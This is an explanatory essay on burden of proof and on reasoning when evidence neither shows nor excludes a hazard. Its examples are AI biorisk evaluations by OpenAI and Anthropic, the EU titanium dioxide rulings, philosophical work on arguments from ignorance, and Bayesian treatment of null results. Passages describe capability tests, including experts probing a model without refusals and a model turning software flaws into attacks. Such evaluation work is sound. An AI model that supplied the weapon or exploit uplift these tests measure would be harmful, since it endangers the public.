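# Burden of proof when the evidence does not rule out a hazard mechanism

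## What a hazard mechanism and a burden of proof are

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim. The side that has it loses the argument if its evidence falls short. The burden matters most in disputes about a danger that nobody has demonstrated or ruled out, because somebody still has to decide what to do, and the side without the burden gets its way in the meantime. Such disputes arise over medicines, pesticides and food additives, and in recent years over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help people make biological weapons.

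OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. Under OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards for High models as a precaution. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, defended the choice in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that OpenAI could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause such harm, but that releasing it without those safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

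The test results were mixed. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on unpublished multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that people normally learn only at the bench. The agent outscored the 80th-percentile PhD expert, who got 63%, but did not beat the 80% that the experts' most common answers would have scored. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the median expert. Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience a good deal, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and they thought a beginner would still need practical skill and judgement.

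More than a year later, OpenAI was in much the same position with a far more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had passed the company's indicative thresholds on three of four biological tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated the model "precautionarily" as High and added that studies with people in real laboratories might change this classification. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has faced similar uncertainty. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under "a higher standard than we are sure is needed". In June 2026 it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which was less capable than its strongest models at the time, gave only "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but it said that this judgment was uncertain too.

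### Hazard, risk and mechanism

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a gas boiler. Risk combines the hazard with exposure (who or what the harm can reach) and the probability that the harm occurs. A faulty boiler is a serious risk next to a bedroom where a family sleeps but hardly a risk in a derelict house that nobody enters, even though the hazard is the same.

A hazard mechanism is a causal route by which something could produce a given harm. One such route for the boiler starts when the burner gets too little air. The gas then burns incompletely and gives off carbon monoxide, a blocked flue keeps the carbon monoxide indoors, and a sleeper breathes it until the blood can no longer carry enough oxygen. The harm follows only if every step happens. An engineer who finds the flue clear has good grounds for thinking that this route is closed, but has learned nothing about whether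 a pipe leaks and could cause an explosion, which is a different mechanism involving the same boiler.

People can know about a hazard without knowing its mechanism. Doctors had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer well before biologists could trace how it did so. People can also agree that a mechanism is possible but disagree about how often it would operate.

In the AI case, the supposed hazard is the model, and the disputed mechanism is that a person who wants to cause mass harm but lacks the skill gets the missing knowledge from it and makes a weapon they could not otherwise have made. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step. She says the person would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test an agent, turn it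 into a weapon and release it, and would face technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

The size of the risk depends on whether that route is open, how many people would try it, how persistent they would be and how many others a release would reach. Two people can therefore agree about the mechanism and still disagree widely about the risk. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic placed the whole subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and said that its staff disagreed about the magnitude.

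### Burden, standard and default

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a question to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides it. The two duties can fall on different parties. In an English criminal trial, a defendant who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it, or the jury will not consider the claim. If the defendant does so, the prosecution has to convince the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence.

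The same division is useful outside court. A biologist who thinks a model could help an attacker may have test scores strong enough to make a company investigate. Those scores meet a burden of production, but whether they should persuade anyone that the model would help a real attacker is a separate question. Much of the disagreement about AI and biology is between people who have confused the two.

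The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. Criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much stricter. The default is what people assume or do while the burden is unmet. For example, the defendant goes free, or the drug stays off the market.

The same evidence can lead to opposite outcomes depending on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the available studies make it 60% likely that a certain compound damages the liver. A prosecutor charges the manufacturer with poisoning a patient, and the only open question at the trial is whether the compound does such damage. A 60% probability leaves a great deal of reasonable doubt, so the manufacturer wins. The manufacturer then applies to sell the compound as a medicine in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration must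 refuse an application if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety. It loses because the same studies leave only a 40% chance that the compound does not damage the liver, which is far too low to demonstrate safety.

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the compound does the damage, and suppose that the court and the regulator both want to be 95% sure. The prosecutor then wins only if *p* is above 0.95, and the manufacturer gets its licence only if *p* is below 0.05. If *p* is between those values, both fail, because each carries the burden of proof. The 95% figure is only for illustration, since courts put no number on reasonable doubt and drug regulators also weigh a medicine's benefits.

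More generally, if the standard is a probability *s* of at least one half, the burden settles every case in which *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*, a band of width 2*s* − 1. That band covers 90% of the scale when the standard is 0.95 and half of it when the standard is 0.75. At 0.5, roughly the civil standard, the burden settles only exact ties. The stricter the standard, the more it matters who has to meet it. Under a rule that requires very strong proof of danger before anyone acts, or very strong proof of safety before anyone sells a product, the side that must supply the proof loses most of the uncertain cases.

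A default is also different from a finding. Neither the acquittal nor the refusal establishes whether the compound is toxic. Treating the lack of proof on one side as proof for the other would be an argument from ignorance. A decision-maker can act while undecided about the facts, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold without claiming that it had.

In effect, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was harmless. It did have some positive grounds for concern, since its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and it thought a series of small gains could push a model over that threshold even if no single gain looked decisive. Its default was also mild, because it released the model with extra safeguards instead of withholding it. If the burden had been on the claim that the model was dangerous, the same test results would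 have allowed a release without those safeguards.

### Dual use and uplift

Something is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that the abilities of its models that drive scientific progress, such as reasoning over biological data or guiding laboratory experiments, could also help people with little expertise recreate biological threats. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast interview with Guerra, the presenter mentions AI models that can design entirely new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, but the presenter treats them as a warning about what may come. Guerra hopes such tools will speed up the discovery of treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

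When a model has both beneficial and harmful uses, either default has a serious drawback. If a developer makes the model refuse questions about viruses, it turns away vaccine researchers as well as attackers, and if the developer leaves it unrestricted, it helps both. Banning a purely harmful product on weak evidence would do little harm to anyone.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using AI, compared with the same person using only other resources such as the internet. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues in which a model uplifts novices if they perform "better than with internet-only resources". A model that answers every question correctly therefore gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same answers with a search engine.

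Nobody can observe one person attempting the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers compare groups. In several trials of written planning, for instance, Anthropic gave one group the internet and another group the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards. If 20 out of 100 people succeed in the first group and 30 out of 100 in the second, the uplift is ten percentage points. A rise from one success in 100 to two is an uplift of one point, but it doubles the number of people who succeed, so results can sound alarming or trivial depending on whether they are reported as a ratio or a difference. Uplift also depends on who takes part. The specialists who tried ChatGPT agent expected people with laboratory experience to benefit in particular, so a figure for beginners would be a poor guide to trained biologists, and vice versa.

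### Why biology is the usual test case

People could misuse general-purpose AI models in many fields. Anthropic reviewed the safety policies that leading AI developers had published by July 2025 and found that every one mentioned biological risk. Anthropic gives two reasons for its own concern about this risk. Unlike a weapon with local effects, a virus can spread far beyond the place where an attacker releases it. The necessary materials and equipment have also become cheaper and easier to get, so more of the remaining difficulty is know-how, which a model might supply.

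Biology is also a hard case for the burden of proof because nobody can ethically test the full mechanism. In a complete test, untrained people would try to make a weapon, some with a model's help and some without, and then release whatever they had made. No ethics board could approve that, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of such weapons. Stopping just before the release would not help much, because the experimenters would already have taught beginners to make a weapon, and the weapon would exist. Volunteers in a study also lack a real attacker's motive, and Guerra says it is difficult to assess whether a model might motivate somebody.

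In computer security, by contrast, researchers can often run the whole attack without hurting anyone. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, it built an imitation of a small online shop's network and tested whether models could reach the sensitive data. None got far without help. By September 2026, OpenAI could say that Astra met its highest threshold for cyber capability, "Critical", after tests in which the model turned software flaws, including two previously unknown ones, into working attacks. In the same document, OpenAI could treat Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. The difference comes partly from what the model can do and partly from what anyone can test.

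In biology, researchers have to make do with what RAND calls "snapshots". They may ask a model about failed experiments, have experts grade a written plan, or give people harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The system card for ChatGPT agent describes one set of advanced biology questions as a "benign proxy" for tasks related to weapons. Anthropic calls its trials of written plans "imperfect proxies" because they leave out access to materials, an attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge (skill and judgement that are hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice).

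An argument from a proxy assumes that performance on the harmless task carries over to the harmful one. A sceptic can object that a good score on questions proves little about laboratory work, and someone more worried can object that a poor score proves little either. OpenAI's own documents support the second objection, since OpenAI describes such test results there as a lower bound on what a model could do with better prompting or further training.

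More realistic proxies are in development. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory in which a newer version of Astra had to plan and carry out work on three harmless organisms. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes, without guidance once a run had begun. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would count as concerning uplift.

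## Shown, not excluded and excluded: three claims that need different evidence

Proxies leave the full biological mechanism untested, so their results seldom settle whether it operates. People often describe this uncertainty in words that claim more than the evidence supports, so stricter terms help. A hazard mechanism is shown if the evidence establishes, to a stated standard, that it operates, and excluded if the evidence establishes, to a stated standard, that it does not. It is not excluded if the evidence does not meet the standard for exclusion, whether or not any evidence supports the mechanism.

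Suppose a tenant worries that carbon monoxide from the basement boiler is reaching her bedroom through a disused chimney. If a bedroom detector registers the gas whenever the boiler runs and never when it is off, an engineer can say the mechanism is shown. If a builder has filled the chimney with concrete, the engineer can say the mechanism is excluded. If the chimney is open and nobody has measured anything, the engineer can only say the mechanism is not excluded.

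### What "not excluded" asserts

Each of these claims depends on how strong the evidence has to be. Let *p* again be the probability that the mechanism operates, given all the evidence, and let *s* be the standard. The mechanism is shown if *p* is at least *s*, excluded if *p* is at most 1 − *s*, and not excluded if *p* is above 1 − *s*. A mechanism with a probability of 8% is excluded under a standard of 90% but not under a standard of 95%. Strictly speaking, a mechanism that is shown is also not excluded, but people usually say "not excluded" only when the mechanism has not been shown either.

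The same rule applies to the absence of the mechanism. If *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*, the band in which the prosecutor and the manufacturer both failed, the mechanism and its absence are both not excluded. Someone who believes there is a danger and someone who believes there is none can then both truthfully say that nobody has ruled out their view.

"Not excluded" describes what people know about the house, so a new measurement can make it false without anything in the house changing. It can also be true because nobody has looked. An engineer who has never visited and one who has spent a week taking inconclusive readings could both use the phrase, and the tenant could not tell from it whether any readings had been taken.

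Philosophers of climate science have studied this problem because they often have to judge forecasts that nobody can test in time. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav objects to calling something possible merely because nothing known excludes it, since that is compatible with complete ignorance. He imagines a six-year-old who thinks a neighbour of the same age has hacked an offline computer game while the computer was switched off. The child knows too little about hacking to exclude this.

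A single probability also represents ignorance poorly. Someone who knows nothing about the chimney has no more reason to say 50% than 5%, yet whichever number they pick will look like knowledge. Katzav prefers possibility theory, a branch of mathematics for describing incomplete knowledge. It gives each hypothesis A a degree of possibility, written Π(A), from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two values, whereas the probabilities of two outcomes that cannot both happen are added together. Since either A or its opposite must be true, at least one of them has a possibility of 1, and both may.

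The theory also defines the necessity of A as N(A) = 1 − Π(not A). If A is the claim that the mechanism operates, then excluding the mechanism means Π(A) = 0, and showing it beyond any doubt means Π(not A) = 0, so N(A) = 1. For someone who knows nothing, Π(A) and Π(not A) are both 1 and both necessities are 0. Katzav points out that agreement adds nothing in this system. If an outcome is fully possible according to each of ten climate models, its possibility is still 1, as it would be with one model. Likewise, reading in ten articles that nobody can rule out a danger gives no more reason to believe in it than reading it in one, unless the articles contain separate evidence.

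### Grades of "not excluded"

Mechanisms that nobody has excluded can still differ greatly in how much supports them. A rough scale has four grades.

| Grade | What people have established | What would raise the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Someone can describe the route without contradiction | A check that the route fits known science and the actual circumstances |
| Consistent with known science | Someone has made that check and found no conflict | A demonstration of at least one uncertain step under realistic conditions |
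| Some steps demonstrated | One or more uncertain steps happen, but others remain untested | Demonstrations of all the remaining steps |
| All steps demonstrated separately, never together | Every step happens on its own | A test of the whole sequence, or evidence of its result in the world |

The tenant's worry is at first only conceivable. It becomes consistent with known science when the engineer finds from the building plans that the chimney connects the two rooms and that warm gas would rise through it. If he then measures carbon monoxide at the burner, he has demonstrated one step of the mechanism. On a later visit, he might release harmless smoke into the chimney and see it come out in the bedroom. He might also confirm, in a sealed room, that gas from such a burner can build up to a dangerous level.

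He would still not have shown that the tenant is in danger. The steps may not connect, because the burner makes too little gas for a dangerous amount to reach the bedroom, or because the chimney draws well only when the boiler is off. Only a measurement in the bedroom while the boiler runs would test the whole sequence. Sometimes, as with smoking and lung cancer, researchers see the result first, while several mechanisms are still possible.

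A higher grade does not always mean a higher probability. Suppose the route has four steps and an expert thinks each is 80% likely once the previous one has happened. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, although every step looks likely. If any step turns out to be impossible, the hazard cannot occur by this route, even if experiments have demonstrated all the other steps.

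The conditions of a demonstration matter too. A burner that produces carbon monoxide when its air supply is deliberately blocked may produce almost none in normal use. The proxy tests of AI models have a similar problem.

### Arguments from ignorance

Someone who argues from ignorance treats a lack of proof as proof of the opposite. They might conclude that a mechanism is real because nobody has disproved it, or that it is absent because nobody has proved it. If both inferences were valid, a mechanism that nobody had proved or disproved would be both real and absent.

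Few people would defend the argument if it were stated outright. More often they slip into it through small changes of wording. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published a new assessment of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in food under the code E171. Maged Younes, who chaired the panel, said in a statement quoted in Medical Xpress' *Additive used in sweets and cakes not safe* (2021) that "we could not exclude genotoxicity concerns". Genotoxicity is the ability of a substance to damage DNA. NutraIngredients' *EFSA rules additive as ‘not safe’ for use in food supplements* (2021), a trade publication article, quoted the same statement but opened by telling readers that the authorities had deemed the additive unsafe "due to genotoxic links", which turned a concern the panel could not exclude into a link.

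FoodNavigator's *Titanium dioxide* (2021) reports that a food policy officer at the European consumer group BEUC said nobody could rule out genotoxicity and that this "means it may harm DNA and hence our health". The statement is correct if "may" means that, for all anyone knows, the pigment harms DNA. But "may" can also mean that the pigment is able to harm DNA in people who eat it, and a failure to rule out genotoxicity cannot establish that. "Can" and "could" are ambiguous in the same way. A reader who takes "we cannot rule out that it causes cancer" to mean "it can cause cancer" has mistaken a gap in the evidence for a finding about the substance.

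Conversely, people treat "no evidence of harm" as if it meant "safe". "No evidence" may mean that researchers looked for harm in good studies and found none, that nobody did any studies, or that the existing studies support some steps of a mechanism but do not show the harm itself. The Institute of Food Science and Technology (IFST), a British professional body, seems to have meant the last of these. Its *EFSA updated scientific opinion on Titanium dioxide (E171)* states that there is "no evidence of harm" and then describes the feared route, in which clumps of very small particles could break up after someone swallows them, and the freed particles could enter cells and damage DNA. A reader who stopped at "no evidence of harm" would not learn that EFSA had reported evidence for parts of that route.

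### When the lack of a finding is a good reason

People nevertheless reason from a lack of evidence all the time, often sensibly. A traveller who finds no midnight train in a complete railway timetable concludes that there is none. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton contends that such arguments are common and legitimate and have an identifiable structure, although textbooks list them as a fallacy.

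On Walton's account, such an argument needs the premise that people have looked for the thing and not found it, and the premise that they would have found it if it were there. The traveller has good reason to believe the second premise because railway companies list all their trains. If half the pages were missing, failing to find a midnight train would mean very little. The conclusion is provisional, and the traveller should give it up on seeing a train pull in at midnight. Hinton (2018) disputes parts of Walton's work in *On Arguments from Ignorance* but also treats the argument as presumptive, meaning that its conclusion stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it.

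Other theorists still call the argument a fallacy. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) contrasts Walton with Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed rules for resolving disagreements through discussion. Under those rules, someone who fails to defend a claim must withdraw it, but the failure does not entitle the other side to assert the opposite. For example, a company that fails to prove its additive safe should stop calling it safe, but its failure does not prove that the additive is harmful.

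Much of this disagreement disappears once the second premise is explicit. The traveller then argues from knowledge about timetables, and van Eemeren and Grootendorst's objection applies to people who leave that knowledge out. A more serious objection to Walton's account in practice is that both sides in a dispute about a hazard often agree that nobody has found the mechanism but disagree about whether anybody would have found it by now. Walton's account identifies the question they need to settle, but to settle it they have to know how sensitive the test was. A search that would probably but not certainly have found the mechanism gives only partial support for the claim that it is absent. The probability calculation for a failed search can show how much.

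The argument is harder to use in the other direction. "If the additive were harmless, someone would have proved it by now" is sound only if researchers would have finished the necessary studies by now. One well-run experiment can sometimes demonstrate harm, but demonstrating harmlessness requires studies that cover the relevant doses, particle sizes and kinds of damage. Researchers may have had no money or reason to do those studies.

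### Verified possibilities

The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) explains that the philosopher Gregor Betz separates possibilities that someone has verified from possibilities that people have only stated. She describes the unverified kind as events that nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible.

Verifying a possibility means showing that a hypothesis is consistent with what people already know. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) stresses that a verified possibility may still be false. Falsifying a possibility is a much stronger result, because it shows that the hypothesis itself is false, given what people know. On the scale above, verification moves a mechanism from "conceivable" to "consistent with known science", and falsification excludes it.

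Betz introduced the distinction to solve a problem for scientific advisers. An adviser who reports only the outcomes that someone has shown to be possible will leave out dangers that nobody has studied yet, but one who reports every outcome that nobody has refuted will have to include many idle suggestions. *Varieties of Possibility* (Betz 2009) proposes a vocabulary with more than one kind of possibility, so that the adviser can report both kinds of outcome and say which is which.

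The choice of boundary can matter a great deal. In a study that Katzav discusses, Le Cozannet and colleagues (2017) took three estimates of the largest possible rise in sea level by 2100 from the scientific literature: 1.5, 2 and 5 metres. A city that has to withstand the worst possible case would build very different sea walls depending on which estimate it accepted.

Katzav objects that Betz's test is too demanding. It requires consistency with everything people know, but even the most thorough climate study tests a prediction against only part of that knowledge. Researchers lack the data, theory and computing power to work out how all the other relevant factors bear on the prediction. Katzav argues that if they had to complete the test before calling an outcome possible, they could hardly advise anyone about the future climate. The test can also be too easy to pass. Where people know almost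 nothing, almost any story is consistent with what they know, as with the six-year-old and the computer game.

Katzav therefore proposes a different test. A hypothesis is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures "the basic way things are" in the relevant field, meaning its circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. To establish a possibility, someone has to show that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about. His example is the idea that carbon dioxide emissions will delay the next ice age. Simple models predicted this early on, but he argues that climate scientists accepted it as an established possibility only when models that represented the main structure of the climate system produced it too.

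Katzav's test suits hazard mechanisms well because it requires a route and some understanding of how the route works. But a danger in a poorly understood field may fail the test for lack of research. Katzav would classify such a danger as a matter of ignorance, which is more honest than calling it possible or impossible. A regulator who must decide soon still needs a way to deal with that ignorance, and the test does not provide one.

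### Arguments from mere possibility

Even a verified possibility may be a poor reason for action. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examined this problem in debates about nanotechnology, where critics feared mind control and self-replicating machines and enthusiasts promised the end of heart disease. He calls an argument a mere possibility argument if it concludes what to do only from the fact that an action may have some consequence. In the negative form, nobody should do A because A can lead to B, and B should not happen. In the positive form, people should do A because it can lead to something good.

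Hansson does not reject all such arguments. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who holds a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think that it is, but the visitor should still put it down, because he would give up only a moment's amusement and ignoring the warning could kill him.

People can produce such arguments without limit. Almost any action or failure to act could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have mentioned, and against picking those that support a view one already holds. He offers two tests for deciding which arguments deserve attention.

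The test of alternative effects is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Someone might want to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ because the devices could turn out to be poisonous after many years. Hansson finds this much less persuasive than the warning about the pistol, since the devices could also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. The test of alternative causes is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics said nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but Hansson replies that almost any useful new technology could do that, so this is no particular reason to stop nanotechnology.

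Both tests apply to AI and biology. The benefits of a dual-use model are alternative effects. Researchers who measure uplift against a group with internet access are in effect running the test of alternative causes as an experiment.

A critic can object that opposing possibilities are as easy to invent as the original ones. Anyone who dislikes a warning can imagine a great benefit from the same technology and claim that the two cancel out. Hansson tries to prevent this by requiring that the opposing effect be at least as plausible and at least as important, but people who disagree about the original danger will often disagree about those comparisons too. Betz calls such arguments "weak and preliminary" because fuller reasoning will replace them, and he suggests treating them as rough aids for building better arguments. Hansson also describes the tests as a first beginning.

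Finding more evidence is the better remedy where it is available. In one of Hansson's examples, a smoker is told that cigarettes can kill him and answers that newspapers report the same about eggs, meat and milk. The other speaker replies that the dangers of those foods are uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of smokers early. The smoker's comparison then fails because the evidence on smoking establishes a probability of death, not just a possibility.

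### Titanium dioxide in the European Union

European authorities judged titanium dioxide under two sets of rules at about the same time. One required evidence that the pigment was safe to eat, and the pigment did not meet that requirement. The other required evidence that its powder could cause cancer when people inhaled it, and the pigment's manufacturers and users won their case under those rules.

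EFSA had already assessed the food additive E171 in 2016 and found that it did not raise a genotoxic concern, according to National Law Review's *EFSA finds titanium dioxide not safe*. Agence Europe's *E171 colouring agent can no longer be considered a safe food additive* adds that EFSA also reported missing data and called for more research. The European Commission asked for an update in March 2020. Matthew Wright, who chaired EFSA's working group on the additive, attributed the new conclusion to "new data and strengthened methods". With more evidence, EFSA withdrew its earlier assurance, although the pigment itself had not become more dangerous.

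EFSA's 2021 evidence on titanium dioxide puts the hazard mechanism under "some steps demonstrated" on the scale above. The body absorbs little swallowed titanium dioxide, but the particles can accumulate. ChemistryViews' *Titanium Dioxide No Longer Considered Safe as a Food Additive* reports that EFSA's panel found the particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes but did not find that they caused gene mutations. The panel did not know how much each of several possible processes contributed to the damage, or whether there was a dose below which no damage would occur. It also had no suitable study of whether the smallest particles cause cancer.

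EFSA's *Titanium dioxide* explains that its experts could not rule out a concern about genotoxicity and therefore no longer considered the additive (E171) safe. They also could not set a safe daily intake. These statements are weaker than a finding that E171 harms the people who eat it, and Wright said that the evidence for general toxic effects was "not conclusive". But EU law allows a food additive only if the available scientific evidence raises no safety concern at the proposed level of use. EFSA's opinion had removed the positive case for safety that E171 needed under this rule, and the EU banned it in food in 2022.

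The dispute about the powder began in 2016, when the French food and environmental safety agency proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. In 2017 a committee of the European Chemicals Agency supported a weaker classification, as a suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted this in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. The rules allow a substance to be classified as a carcinogen only if it has the intrinsic property of causing cancer, so the authorities had to supply positive evidence, although "suspected" required weaker evidence than "presumed".

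Manufacturers, importers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. Its main reason concerned one study in which rats inhaled the dust. Titanium dioxide particles tend to clump together, and a clump takes up more room in the lungs than the same mass of solid pigment because it contains empty space. The committee had used the density of separate particles to estimate how full the rats' lungs were, so it may have underestimated the load. This mattered because rats with overloaded lungs can develop tumours even if the dust's chemistry does not itself cause cancer. The court held that the Commission, which had relied on the committee, had made a manifest error in treating the study as acceptable and reliable.

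The General Court's further reason was that the Commission had not met the requirement of an intrinsic property. According to the trade publication European Coatings, the court considered that the risk came only from too many particles in the lungs, which is not an effect of the chemical substance itself. France and the Commission appealed. Bergeson and Hutton report that both accused the court of exceeding the limits of judicial review and misreading the term "intrinsic properties". In February 2025 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it overturn the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide*.

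The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, but on narrower grounds than many reports suggested. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide* (2025), the General Court went too far when it decided for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study, and that was enough to uphold the annulment. The Court of Justice did not examine the arguments about intrinsic properties, because the General Court had included that ground only for completeness.

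European Coatings reported that the Court of Justice had confirmed the view that titanium dioxide has no carcinogenic properties of its own. The German company BKV went further with the headline *Titanium dioxide classified as non-carcinogenic*. No court or agency had classified it that way. The judges had removed a warning because the assessment behind it was flawed. This meant the hazard had not been properly shown, but BKV reported it as absent.

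The two outcomes are compatible because they concerned different routes into the body, different kinds of damage and different studies. For the same reason, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the burden of proof, but it does illustrate how that burden worked in each case. An unresolved doubt was enough to end the additive's use in food, whereas the classification of the powder fell because of a flaw in the assessment of one study.

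The reason the Court of Justice gave would not by itself prevent a new classification after a better assessment. Lawyers would then have to return to the question the Court left open, whether tumours that arise because dust overloads the lungs count as an effect of the substance or only of the amount inhaled. Bailleux, a legal scholar, calls this problem of meaning "thorny" and criticises the Court for its reluctance to review the scientific assessment in earnest.

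## How much a failed search for the mechanism proves

Walton pointed out that an argument from ignorance depends on whether the search would have found the mechanism if it were there. People can use basic probability theory to work out how far a particular failed search should change their minds.

### What a null result does to a probability

A test gives a null result when it does not detect the effect it was designed to detect. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

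Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that carbon monoxide from the boiler reaches the tenant's bedroom. He leaves a detector there overnight. If gas gets in, the detector has a 90% chance of detecting it, so its power is 90%. If no gas gets in, it has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm.

In the morning the detector has registered nothing. Either gas got in and the detector missed it, which had a probability of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or no gas got in and the detector correctly registered nothing, which had a probability of 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Gas accounts for 0.03 of the total of 0.695, so the probability of gas has fallen from 30% to about 4%. With a cheap detector whose power is only 35%, the same calculation gives 0.195 out of 0.86, so the probability falls only to about 23%.

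The engineer has used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If M is the claim that the mechanism operates and N is a null result, then:

P(M | N) = P(N | M) × P(M) / [P(N | M) × P(M) + P(N | not M) × P(not M)]

Here P(N | M) is the probability of a null result if the mechanism operates, which is 1 minus the power.

The effect of power is easier to see in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a test has power *w* and false alarm rate *a*, a null result multiplies the odds on the mechanism by (1 − *w*) / (1 − *a*). This is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a null result if the mechanism exists divided by its probability if the mechanism doesn't. If the test never gives false alarms, a null result at 90% power cuts the odds by 90%. With false alarms on 5% of nights, the good detector cuts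 them by 89% and the cheap one by 32%.

The table shows what different detectors would do to the engineer's initial 30%, with the same rate of false alarms.

| Power | Probability after a null result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 35% | 23% | 75% |
| 60% | 15% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 89% |

If a gas detector has a power of 5%, meaning it sounds 5% of the time when gas is present, and it sounds just as often when there is no gas, the engineer learns nothing from either an alarm or silence. If its power is 35% and its false alarm rate is still 5%, an alarm is strong evidence of gas, but silence is only weak evidence against it.

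To exclude the mechanism to a standard of 95%, the engineer has to bring its probability down to 5%, which takes a search with a power of about 88%. Six null results from cheap detectors would also be enough, provided that the detectors fail independently. If all six stand beside the same open window, the last five add very little. Many small studies that could all miss the mechanism in the same way are weak evidence for the same reason.

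Power is itself an estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the good detector's battery was flat, so it would have stayed silent even if there was gas. The probability of gas after a quiet night then rises from 4% to about 8%, and the engineer can no longer exclude the mechanism at a 95% standard.

People who start with different probabilities will end with different ones. A tenant who was 80% sure of a leak should still put the chance at 30% after a quiet night with the good detector. But she and the engineer can agree on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the test result changes the odds.

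These sums contradict the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, taken literally. A post on Econlib quotes a short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If seeing some evidence would raise the probability of a claim, then failing to see it must lower the probability, because the original probability is a weighted average of the two possible later ones. The cheap detector had a 14% chance of sounding, which would have raised the probability to 75%, and an 86% chance of silence, which lowered it to 22.7%. The weighted average is 30%, the engineer's original probability.

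But the reduction can be tiny. Yudkowsky's example is gaps in the fossil record. Animals rarely leave fossils, so a missing fossil is very weak evidence that the animal never existed. The saying is good advice about weak searches, but not about searches that would almost certainly have found the thing if it existed.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

In medicine the saying is best known as a warning about a statistical mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, discussed results that researchers call "not significant", by convention those with a p-value above 5%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is really no difference. Altman and Bland accepted that a significant difference may be too small to matter to patients, but thought misreading non-significant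 results was a far greater problem.

Suppose researchers give a compound to 100 people and a placebo to another 100. Liver tests are abnormal for 24 people in the compound group and 20 in the placebo group. The difference is far from significant (p is about 0.49). But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences that fit the data, runs from 7 percentage points fewer abnormal results with the compound to 15 points more. If the compound raised the rate from 20% to 30%, a trial of this size would have only about a 37% chance of a significant result. The trial is about as informative as the cheap detector. To raise that chance to 90%, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group.

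*Replication of null results* points out that even a study with 80% power will miss the effect it assumes one time in five. Many scientists nevertheless report non-significant results as findings of no effect. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 statements about such results in article abstracts and classified 63% as claims that there was no effect and only 26% as correct statements that there was no significant difference.

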